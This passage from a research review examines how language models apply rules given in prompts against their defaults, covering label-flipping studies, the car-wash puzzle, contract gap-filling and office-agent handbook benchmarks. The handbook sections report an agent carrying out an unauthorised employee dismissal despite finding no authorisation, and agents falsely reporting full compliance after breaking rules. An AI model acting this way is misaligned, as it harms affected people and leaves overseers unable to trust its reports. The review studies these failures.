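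Recent work on small models challenges the finding about random labels and leaves the one about flipped labels in dispute. In a test with four possible answers, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports accuracy of 78% to 92% with correct, balanced labels and 45% to 73% with random ones, even though the paper starts from the premise that random labels barely reduce accuracy. The earlier finding may therefore depend on the task and the number of options.

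Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped the labels on examples given to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews correctly 90.4% of the time without examples, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The flipped examples left it near chance, unable to apply either the usual or the flipped meaning of the labels consistently. The paper's finding that models "override" the usual meaning exactly 0% of the time is uninformative, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

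*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that examples in a prompt taught flipped labels poorly and that retraining worked much better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, found that every model it tested, including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a supplied text. Several improved when given more examples.

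There is less evidence about large current models. Tong and colleagues gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model examples that used a multiplication sign where the answers required addition. Its confidence in the correct digits recovered as the examples accumulated if they all misused the sign in the same way, but stayed low if the signs varied from one example to the next. This suggests that a larger model can learn an unusual convention from consistent examples, but Qwen is not one of the strongest commercial models, and a sign is simpler than a rule about tenancies.

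### Reading too much into an example

The opposite error is to learn more from an example than it supports. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, studied generic statements, such as "Birds fly", which people accept even though they know of exceptions. They asked seven open models whether such a statement was true. They then mentioned an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again with the earlier "yes" still in the conversation. Agreement fell significantly in every model. On abstract statements of the form "Birds have property P", it fell to zero in four models.

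Dropping an abstract statement after a counterexample is understandable, because the model has no other information about property P. But agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the statement, as "Owls fly" does, and when it was irrelevant. After supporting examples, one model kept fewer than 10% of the abstract statements. Repeating the question may explain part of the effect, because it can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Leidinger and colleagues conclude that the models treated exceptions much as people do, which is hard to reconcile with their observation that people keep the generic statement. The models were medium-sized and are now old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

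A model can also generalise from its own earlier decisions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after a model had correctly allowed an action in one case, it was more likely to allow the action in a similar case where a restriction still applied.

Liu found an extreme form of over-reading when all the examples had the same answer. Liu tested six base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". After eight examples labelled "cat", they were given a description of a dog. None of the six was right more than 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. The largest model's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

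Eight approvals with no refusals could therefore mislead an adviser about more than the notice period, because the model might approve whatever comes next. Chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points in one instruction-tuned model, so a finished adviser is probably less vulnerable than a base model. Liu also found that one correct counterexample fixed the problem when it came immediately before the question, but had no effect when it came first.

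Over-reading could also explain the remark about registered post. If a worked example described a landlord who sent her letter that way, a model could mistake the detail for a requirement. The firm would think the model had invented the requirement, although the idea came from the firm's own example.

### Description or mechanism

Researchers use the Bayesian account either to describe a model's behaviour or to explain the mechanism behind it. The descriptive claim is that a model's answers change with the examples roughly as Bayes' theorem predicts, whatever happens inside the model. The mechanistic claim is that the model represents the candidate rules and updates something like a probability for each.

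The Bayesian description works well in simple settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that models trained on mixtures of tasks behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors. Tong and colleagues use the ideal predictor as a reference point and allow for a gap between it and the real model. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models sequences, such as dice rolls, whose odds shifted over time. The models' estimates resembled Bayesian ones but gave older evidence less weight, by an amount that varied between models. The models also often started from poor priors. In the simple Bayesian calculation, the order of the examples should not matter, so this discounting departs from it, as does the effect Liu found of the counterexample's position.

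Asking a model to state its probabilities is a harder test. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using the game of twenty questions and a simulated laboratory with invented proteins. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning models calculated the right probabilities when an exact solution existed, and came close on harder problems if they could also run code. So current models can do the calculation when asked to. But an adviser that reads three approved notices hasn't been asked to, and it may not explicitly weigh the possible rules before replying to the landlord.

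Evidence for a mechanism has to come from inside the model. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences produced by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state at every point in a sequence. The researchers could recover these probabilities from the models' internal activity with a linear formula, which explained 83% to 99% of the variation in them at the best layer. Bigelow and colleagues also argue that examples change a model's internal belief in a concept as well as its answers. But a quantity that researchers can read from a model's activity may play no part in producing the answer.

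Liu argues against Bayesian updating as the mechanism. When the examples used varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu contends that a Bayesian learner should have treated the nonsense as uninformative and gone back to sensible answers. This argument is not decisive, because "choose a label from this list" is itself a rule that the examples support. Liu has stronger evidence from the layers of a small Llama model that had seen only "cat" labels. The middle layers encoded "dog" almost perfectly for descriptions of dogs, and the later layers replaced it with "cat". Bayesian updating alone does not obviously explain why a model would compute the right answer and then discard it.

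## The view that departures are heuristic reasoning

A model that tells the letting firm's landlord "30 days" may have recognised an ordinary question about notice and given the ordinary answer, without weighing the firm's rule against anything or using the details that make this case unusual. If so, errors should cluster in unusual cases that look ordinary.

This view also explains why models add details that the guidance doesn't contain, which competition between stored knowledge and the supplied text explains poorly. For example, people often send important letters by registered post, so a model that fills in what people usually do may mention it even when the guidance doesn't.

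### Two meanings of heuristic

Psychologists disagree about whether heuristics, or mental shortcuts, are mainly a source of error or mainly a sensible way to decide. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman emphasised the errors, though they accepted that the shortcuts usually work. With anchoring, a judgement stays too close to whatever number or fact came first. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. With representativeness, people judge a case by how closely it resembles a stereotype. These errors are systematic, so anyone who knows the shortcut can predict which way people will go wrong.

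Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a heuristic can work well because it ignores information. Their procedure "take-the-best" can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It checks cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether one of the cities is the national capital, and uses only the first cue that separates the two. In tests on German cities, it did about as well as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every cue. Its success depends on the environment, meaning the mix of cases it is used on.

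The two accounts differ on how to view a model that answers from the default. For Tversky and Kahneman, "30 days" would be a bias, and a tester should look for the feature of the question that triggered it. For Gigerenzer, it could be the result of a good procedure used in the wrong environment. An answer of 30 days might be right for nearly all the landlords who consult a general assistant, but it is always wrong at a firm whose rule is 90 days. Firms also have most reason to write a rule down when their practice differs from the usual one, so a default that is accurate in general may do badly on the points that guidance covers.

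On either account, calling an error heuristic implies a pattern in the model's answers. The same cue should shift the answer even when the wording or subject changes. The errors should run in the direction expected from the cue, and ideally a tester could forecast them. Changing a fact that ought to matter should also barely change the answer.

### Filling gaps in real contracts

Contract law offers a good test of how far a model relies on what is usual. Contracts often fail to cover a problem that later arises, and a court may then have to supply the missing term. Many scholars have assumed that the rest of the contract is weak evidence of what the parties would have agreed. The law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested that assumption in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took three contracts from American court files, masked one clause in each, and asked readers to decide a dispute that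 the clause would have settled.

In the first contract, a talent agency had arranged a rapper's concert. In the invented dispute, the rapper cancelled after a fall. The masked clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In the second, an injured worker hired a law firm and accepted a $60,000 settlement from his employer the next day without telling the firm. The masked clause entitled the firm to its full percentage. In the third, a tea company told its supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The masked clause let the supplier charge for stock it held because of an order or forecast.

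Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would yield 25%. The 465 lay readers averaged 55% correct, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59%. The differences among these groups were not statistically significant. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

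The models did less well on a second question, which asked about the exact terms of the hidden clause, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. Models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. On the bottles contract, 84 model runs got the first question right, but none of them got the second right. The hidden clause let the supplier charge the current market price or an amount based on materials and storage, but 81 of the 84 runs chose the contract price printed in the first section. They seem to have chosen it because it was conspicuous.

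### How much came from the contract

To find out what the models were relying on, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test with only each contract's title. They also tested versions of the contracts rewritten to favour the other side. If the models had worked entirely from the text, their accuracy should have fallen sharply without it and stayed the same when it was rewritten. In another test, Arbel and Hoffman masked one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nearly all in 2025 and 2026, and had a model judge whether each hidden clause matched the usual market or legal term.

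| Test | Correct answers from the models |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| Title only | 68% |
| Contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 contracts, hidden clause usual | 93.6% |
| 119 contracts, hidden clause unusual | 59.8% |

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success comes from general expectations about deals and one third from the language of the particular contract. The results fit that split. The models beat guessing by 43 points when they had only the title and by 63 points when they had the contract, so the title alone was enough for 68% of the improvement.

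Results for individual contracts differed widely from that average. Removing the text did not lower accuracy for the law firm's fee or the bottles, but it reduced accuracy on the rapper's contract almost to chance. Another section of the rapper's contract also came close to stating the answer. It specified that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, but not how much the agency would receive or what would forfeit it. The leading models scored over 90% on this contract and lay readers scored 32%, so part of the models' advantage may have come from finding a relevant sentence in a long document.

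The 119 contracts show the pattern a heuristic should produce. Accuracy was 98% on promissory notes, which follow standard templates, and 61% on clauses about indemnity, which parties negotiate individually. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors. All six models failed on five of them, and in each of those five the clause reversed a convention. One clause, for instance, let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. The models probably did not succeed by remembering the documents, because companies filed 112 of the contracts after the training data for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended, and both models did as well on those as overall.

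These figures also illustrate Gigerenzer's point about environments. The overall accuracy of 87% implies that roughly 97 of the 119 hidden clauses were usual ones. If half had been unusual, the same two rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 77%, because the models would have applied the same procedure to a harder mix of cases.

Arbel and Hoffman found the errors hard to predict. Using 145 other contracts, they tried to identify the hard disputes in advance by screening them with two weaker models. One attempt succeeded and another failed, with no reliable gain overall. They could identify hard disputes only afterwards, by checking which ones other models had got wrong without the contract. On those disputes, supplying the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. The text corrected many false expectations, but the questions were yes-or-no, so the models still did no better than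 chance.

### A favourable reading, and its limits

Arbel and Hoffman read their results as good news for contracts and for models. The clauses of a deal depend on one another, since the price reflects who bears which risk, and the risks reflect how the deal can end. The visible clauses are therefore evidence of what a missing one says. On this reading, expectations about typical deals are part of good interpretation. Human experts rely on them too, and sometimes err in the same way. On the bottles contract, lawyers did worse than lay readers, and most of those who got it wrong assumed that only signed purchase orders counted. That assumption is sensible and probably matches the industry norm, but these parties had agreed to something else.

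They propose that each side in a dispute could submit a model's prediction as evidence, disclosing the prompt and the model version so that the other side can challenge the prediction. They do not want models to replace judges.

Their claim that models still beat every human group on unusual deals needs some care, because it compares models on hard material with people on different material. The models scored about 60% on unusual clauses and on rewritten contracts, while the lawyers scored 59% on the three original contracts. No human group answered questions about the rewritten contracts or the 119 others. The sorting into usual and unusual clauses also came from a model, and they call it suggestive.

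The experiment also differs from the landlord's case because the hidden term was absent from the prompt, so a model that supplied the usual term contradicted no rule and made a reasonable guess. The landlord's adviser has the 90-day rule in its prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence about additions, which occur where guidance is missing, and about how far surrounding text can move a model away from its default. It can't show how often a model would give the default despite an explicit clause to the contrary.

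### The car-wash problem

A simpler puzzle isolates a single cue, the short distance. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

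*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Li who studied attention heads) measured how likely seven openly available models were to answer "walk" or "drive" at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and, as a comparison, a coffee shop. The preference for walking weakened with distance along a similar curve for both destinations, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had determined the models' answers about the car wash, distance would not have affected them.

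At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3.5-27B's log-odds in favour of walking were 6.1 for the coffee shop (about 450 to 1) and 2.4 for the car wash (about 11 to 1). The need to bring the car cut the odds by a factor of 40, but the model still recommended walking.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that favored driving to the car wash. Its odds of walking to the coffee shop were only about 2.5 to 1, so a twentyfold cut was enough to reverse them. It got the answer right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even though at this distance it responded less to the need for the car than one model that got the answer wrong.

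These results are good evidence that distance is a stable cue. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings, and similar curves appeared for a petrol station and a tyre shop. But they do not fit a strict definition of a heuristic, because a procedure that used only distance would have treated the car wash and the coffee shop alike. The models took the car into account but gave it too little weight. This is closer to a weighted sum of cues than to Gigerenzer's take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options.

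It is uncertain how much more the distance influences the answer than the goal does. In their first published abstract, Li and colleagues put the influence of distance at 8.7 to 38 times that of the goal. They replaced each phrase in turn and compared how much the answer changed. Changing "100m" to "100km" tests the distance, and changing the car wash to buying a coffee tests the goal. But 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement. With vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home", the ratio for the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 19. In the revised paper, they treat the comparison as qualitative only, and the original figures should not be quoted as measurements of relative influence.

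### Beyond the car wash

Models have less trouble with most hidden requirements. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 everyday questions that set a tempting cue, such as a low price or a short distance, against an unstated requirement. When the requirement applied, 14 models averaged 84% correct. They scored 62% when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash, and 82% to 93% on other kinds of requirement. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

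Models do much worse on a harder benchmark, mainly because of how it was built. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and added numbers meant to prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 55% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers kept questions on which a strong model had failed, so these rates show where models are weak but are weak evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use. Models succeeded less often on requests with more numbers.

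Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Tang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from *BrainBench*, a set of 100 brainteasers. Tang suggests that models learn from millions of examples that people walk to nearby places, then fail to apply what they know about cars. That would be a Gigerenzer-style error, in which a good rule of thumb fails on a case designed to defeat it.

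But some of the failures that Wu and colleagues recorded do not look like heuristic reasoning. The model GLM-5.1 carried out 29% of the impossible requests without comment and avoided the trap in 27%. In the remaining 44%, it recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. Ignoring the decisive fact cannot explain these cases, so something else must, perhaps a tendency to please the user.

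### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Even a correct answer can come from a heuristic. A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may answer "drive" to every question of this type because driving is the cautious choice. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, one small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer, for example by changing a couch to a lamp where weight matters. They included a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version.

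Their main measure, selectivity, is a subtraction:

selectivity = rate of choosing the cautious option when the requirement applies − rate of choosing it when the requirement does not

A model that always gets both versions right scores 1, and one that always says "drive" scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 had rates of 92% and 31%, for a score of 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, but this overstates their performance because their own ratings were used to select the pairs in the test. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.88.

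All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Ordinary tests include only cases where the requirement applies, so a model can score well by being cautious, without understanding when the requirement applies. Such tests can also make a poor remedy look good. Li and colleagues used the 100 pairs to test three general prompts on four models. One prompt, for example, asked the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model significantly improved selectivity, and the gain was small.

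A letting firm could test its adviser in the same way, using two landlords whose tenants both receive notice on 4 March. The first tenancy has a fixed term that ends on 31 August this year, and the second had one that ended on 31 August last year. Under the firm's rule, the first notice can't expire before 31 August, but the second can expire on 2 June. An adviser that answers 2 June for both has missed the exception. One that answers 31 August for both has applied the exception where it doesn't belong, but would still pass a test that included only the first landlord.

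The grader also needs notes that give the right answer for the version it is marking. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers to the version without the requirement, using notes written for the version with it, the model rejected 95 of 96 correct answers. With notes that gave the right answer for each version, it made no mistakes marking 480 responses.

### Heuristic, word association or reasoning

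The word "heuristic" may describe these errors without explaining them. A person who uses a shortcut follows some procedure, whereas a model may have learned only that "50 metres away" and "walk" often occur together. The first abstract of *The Model Says Walk* gave some support to this explanation, reporting patterns "more consistent with keyword associations than compositional inference". The revised version makes no claim about what happens inside the models.

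An association between words should weaken when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The six phrasings of the car-wash question test this only partly, because all of them stated a distance, so they cannot show whether models respond to distance as a cue or to particular keywords. Li and colleagues also asked where to get a tyre repaired, and gave a nearby business names that sounded more and more connected with cars. Models chose that business more often as the name changed, which looks like word association, although the last name was a petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres. Li and colleagues drew no conclusion from this test.

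Older studies have a similar problem. Several from 2023 and 2024 found biases like those of humans in models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One used the "Linda" problem, in which people rate a woman who sounds politically active as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Textbooks discuss this problem and the usual mistake at length, so a model that makes the mistake may be repeating what it learned from text rather than judging by resemblance.

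*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to reasoning in general, focusing on abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from an effect, such as rain from a wet lawn. A stronger form, inference to the best explanation, compares several candidates. Footprints by a window and a missing laptop could mean that there was a burglary or that a friend borrowed the laptop, and a broken lock would favour the burglary. Models often produce such conclusions. On this account, they do so because people have written a lot of reasoning like this, and a model trained to continue text reproduces its form. The model can offer a plausible explanation, but it needs another system to check that explanation against the world.

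A convincing explanation from a model acting as an adviser is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the model tells the landlord that 30 days is standard because it gives tenants reasonable time to move, that reason may have played no part in the choice of 30.

The argument is less persuasive as a claim about what models can't do. A system trained only to predict words might still learn to weigh evidence if that helped it predict them. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether models form some internal picture of the world, and the studies that recovered probabilities from models' internal activity give that idea some support. In the contract experiment, answers also changed when the text changed, whether or not that counts as reasoning. A tester can use a description such as "short distances count for too much" to predict errors without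 settling whether the model reasons. But if word association causes the errors, rewording the text without changing its meaning could make the prediction fail, so the tester should vary the wording before relying on it.

### When the expected biases do not appear

Professional judgements are a harder test for the view, because the errors there may not match any familiar heuristic. In Poland, boards assess whether people with disabilities need constant or long-term care because their ability to live independently is substantially limited. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of fictional people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each participant rated the person's functioning from 1 to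 5 and then decided whether the person needed such care.

They tested for two heuristics. For anchoring, they moved the description of a child's difficulties to the beginning of the report without changing the content. For representativeness, they attached a photograph of the person looking distressed instead of neutral or happy. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models.

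Yet the decisions looked inconsistent. They were not significantly related to the ratings in either group, though one would expect people with lower ratings to receive care more often. The models granted care about as often as the physicians and less often than the psychologists. The two heuristics were not the reason for any unreliability in these judgements.

Both findings are tentative. Wodziński and colleagues warn that the manipulations may have been too subtle and that the samples were small. A study with a small sample can miss a real anchoring effect or a real link between ratings and decisions.

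A narrow reading of the Polish rule may also explain the apparent inconsistency more simply. The rule depends on whether people can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most of the models, like most of the physicians, took this to mean eating, washing, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Someone who reads the phrase narrowly can, without contradiction, rate a child with severe speech and reading difficulties as impaired and refuse long-term care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception, because it included communication in its definition but did not grant care more often as a result, so its decisions seemed to follow a narrower rule than the one it stated.

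## The view that models fail to carry out rules they have read

On the view that the main problem is carrying out rules, models often depart from guidance because they misapply a rule that they have read and could explain if asked. For example, an adviser that tells the landlord "Give 90 days' notice, to end on 30 May" has quoted the right rule but wrongly counted the 90 days from the date on her letter.

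If stored knowledge or a shortcut caused most errors, the errors should largely disappear when the model's habitual answer is also the one the rule gives. Failures to carry out the rule should persist in those cases and become more common as a case requires more rules or steps.

Even the landlord's case takes several steps. The adviser has to find the rule on notice and work out when the tenant will receive the letter. It has to check whether the tenancy has a fixed term and, if so, which of two dates is later. It then has to report the result accurately, including anything it assumed. A mistake at any step makes the advice wrong, though in most cases the adviser will still have quoted the rule correctly.

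### Office work under a company handbook

The most realistic evidence comes from simulated office jobs. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) built 65 tasks for the data-labelling company Surge AI. The tasks are set at ten fictional companies and cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The model works as an agent, which means it can use software as well as write replies. It can read files, send email, post in the company chat and edit the calendar.

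The requests are short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails. The rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which the model must open and read. Specialists wrote ten handbooks by adapting real policies, and the task builders then changed details such as deadlines, spending limits and the names of approvers, so a model that has seen one version can't rely on remembering it. In some tasks a message, such as a correction from the person who wrote the handbook, properly overrides it, so following the handbook word for word can also be a mistake.

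Programs grade each run by inspecting the files, messages and calendar entries the model leaves behind. Each task has about 13 conditions on average. Just over a quarter of these require the model not to do something, such as send an email the handbook prohibits. A run passes only if it meets every condition.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, 36.2% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%, and 21 of the 30 model configurations passed less than 14%. None of the models available when the benchmark was released in June passed more than 22%.

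### An unauthorised dismissal

In one task, a model failed after doing most of the work correctly. It was assisting a university's human resources department, whose handbook barred it from starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorisation from either the HR director or the employee relations specialist. The vice president of administration emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. According to Surge AI's account, the email named two people as present for the conversation, but neither had authorised the dismissal. The assistant should have held the request and referred it to someone with the authority to decide.

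GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three runs the researchers examined. It opened a ticket, told IT to revoke the employee's access, requested final pay, changed the staff roster and announced the departure in the company chat. In one run, at its highest reasoning setting, the model searched for written authorisation from the two people named in the handbook, found none, and dismissed the employee anyway.

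That run is hard to explain as a failure to find or understand the rule, since the model had identified which document to look for. But the model may have been able to apply the rule. The user had also told it to complete any action due "within X days" immediately, and the order came from a senior manager. GPT-5.5 may have given these more weight than the handbook, which would make the case partly a conflict between instructions. In its closing summary, the model described the dismissal as one of the actions due within a set number of days, which supports this reading.

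### Missed rules, conditions and exceptions

A handbook task combines many demands, so it can be hard to tell which one caused the model to fail. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, tested the steps more directly with 96 written scenarios and no tools. They took simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and made them more complex by adding conditions, exceptions and conflicts. For each scenario, the model had to pick the five rules it needed from a list of 200. A second model scored each answer out of 100 against a marking scheme. None of the 11 models tested averaged more than 54.

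Models often failed to find all the rules. The best model missed 27% of them when all five came from the same kind of source (Kimi K2.6) and 37.5% when they came from different kinds (Claude Opus 4.6). Shortening the list helped MiniMax M2.7, which cited 58.5% of the relevant rules when the list had 200 and 84.8% when it had only the five it needed. But it still scored 40.5 out of 100 with the short list, so it had other problems besides finding the rules.

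A model can also misjudge whether a rule's conditions are met simply because it doesn't check the facts. In one of the handbook tasks, a pharmacy needed an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment. Its handbook prohibited submitting laboratory results more than six months old. The results dated from 29 September 2025 and the task took place on 30 March 2026, so they were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the results file, even though the date was in the file's name. A letting adviser that never asked when the tenant would receive the letter would make the same kind of mistake.

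When a rule has an exception, a model must also check whether the exception applies. Yu and colleagues give the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, does not refund opened items, but does refund defective ones. An adviser that stops at the second rule will wrongly turn away a customer who opened the box and found a broken product. Of the six types of rule tested, those with exceptions had the lowest success rate. Models found and correctly applied them 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules that conflict with another rule, the type they handled best. The difference is modest, so exceptions seem to make a general weakness somewhat worse rather than create a separate problem.

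### Combining rules

Scores fell most steeply when one conclusion depended on another. They averaged 68 when the longest chain in a scenario had two steps, 40 when it had three and 31 when it had four. It made little difference whether one conclusion fed into several later ones.

Just over a quarter of the answers cited all five relevant rules. Even among these, 66% misapplied at least one rule they cited, 75% had errors in connecting the steps, and 66% failed on the final answer. Better retrieval alone would therefore not have prevented these errors. The share with a misapplied rule was higher than among all answers (55%), perhaps because an answer that cites more rules has more chances to misapply one.

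These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current advisers. Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could, and reasoning should help most on long chains. They also gave points for matching a reference chain of steps, so a model could lose marks for steps it didn't write down. The scoring was also imprecise. When people marked samples of the same answers, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with the marking model's, while two people agreed with each other at 0.94 or above on most of those samples.

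However, reasoning does not prevent every error in combining facts, and it can introduce some. In a finance task from *HANDBOOK.md*, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. One $7,500 item had an approval message, but the junior analyst who had spent the money had posted it himself. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, noticed that the item was over the limit, found the message and looked up five people's profiles to see who had written it. Although it then had every fact it needed, it mistook the analyst for the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

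### False reports of compliance

An adviser's last step is to tell the user what it did. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly all the failed handbook runs they read ended with the model confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini reported that it had handled the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Claude Opus 4.8 sent the real finance controller a message saying that every item over $5,000 had documented approval.

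They describe the model's own report as the least reliable thing it produced. They base this on reading failed runs and did not count how often the reports were wrong, so they can't give a rate. Failed runs are also little evidence about how a model describes its successes, which it could do accurately. But a user who sees only the report can't tell a correct run from a failed one, since both end with much the same statement.

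These reports need not be deliberate deception. A model that has learned how office summaries usually read could produce an account of the procedure without consulting the record of its own actions. This would resemble a problem Floridi and colleagues described in models' explanations, where a plausible reason may have played no part in the answer. Whatever the cause, an adviser's assurance that it has checked for a fixed term is poor evidence that it did. The landlord would learn more if the adviser gave the date it used, because she could check that herself.

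### Separating inability from habit

A model that gets a rule wrong may be unable to carry it out, or it may be able to but revert to its usual answer. Researchers can use programs to tell these apart, because they can change what a symbol means without changing anything else. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models programs in a simplified version of C, with formal rules defining every operation. The models had to work out the final values of the variables.

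The programs came in three versions. In the first, the symbols had their usual meanings. In the second, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" subtracted and "−" added. In the third, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced those symbols, and only the supplied rules gave their meanings. The calculation was equally long in all three.

A model has almost no habits about the unfamiliar letters, so if it does well with them but badly with the swapped symbols, it can carry out the rules and habit is the problem. If it does badly with both, habit can't be the whole explanation. Errors when the symbols keep their usual meanings also suggest that the model has trouble carrying out the rules, because the rule and the habit then give the same answer.

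The table shows the percentage of programs for which a model got every final value right. People wrote the short programs, which had a median length of 19 lines. Software randomly generated the long ones, which had a median length of 794 lines.

| Programs and model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Short, QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
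| Short, GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Short, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Long, GPT-5-mini | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Long, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 39 | 47 |

On short programs, the two 32-billion-parameter models mostly failed because they gave familiar symbols their usual meanings instead of the ones in the rules. QwQ followed the rules for 86% of the programs when the symbols were new, but only 7% when familiar symbols had new meanings. GPT-5-mini showed the same weakness to a lesser degree, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely showed it. QwQ had understood the notation. In a separate multiple-choice test, most models matched formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the meanings had changed.

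With long programs, however, length and complexity became a larger obstacle than habit. Gemini failed on 31% of them even when the symbols had their usual meanings, and habit can't explain those failures. Its failure rate was 53% with new symbols, and only eight points higher when the familiar symbols were swapped.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for a complete record of every rule applied and every intermediate value in the short programs. No model got more than 35% of these records right. Gemini scored 32% with the usual meanings and 35% with the swapped ones, so conflict with habit does not explain its low scores. Yet it gave the right final values for nearly all of the same programs. A model can evidently reach a correct result without being able to list the steps exactly, which is another reason to be cautious about its account of its own work.

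The paper's title is therefore too broad. Its results support the claim that many of the models rely on habit, but not that Gemini does so on short programs. The newest models tested date from 2025.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a much easier test. They described a penalty shoot-out in which two teams each took five shots, and asked which team had won. Then they changed the rules but kept the amount of counting the same. In one version a miss scored the point, in another the lowest score won, and in another the teams earned ice cream instead of points.

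The two reasoning models were right every time in all seven versions. Seven of the other models, in a higher price band, averaged 94% under ordinary scoring, 95% when the prize was ice cream and 85% when the rule was reversed so that misses scored. This looks like habit, because accuracy fell with the reversed rule but not with the odd prize. But the test has no version that removes habit, as the unfamiliar letters do, and counting misses may be a little harder. Albright and colleagues accept that the wrong answers could be chance errors.

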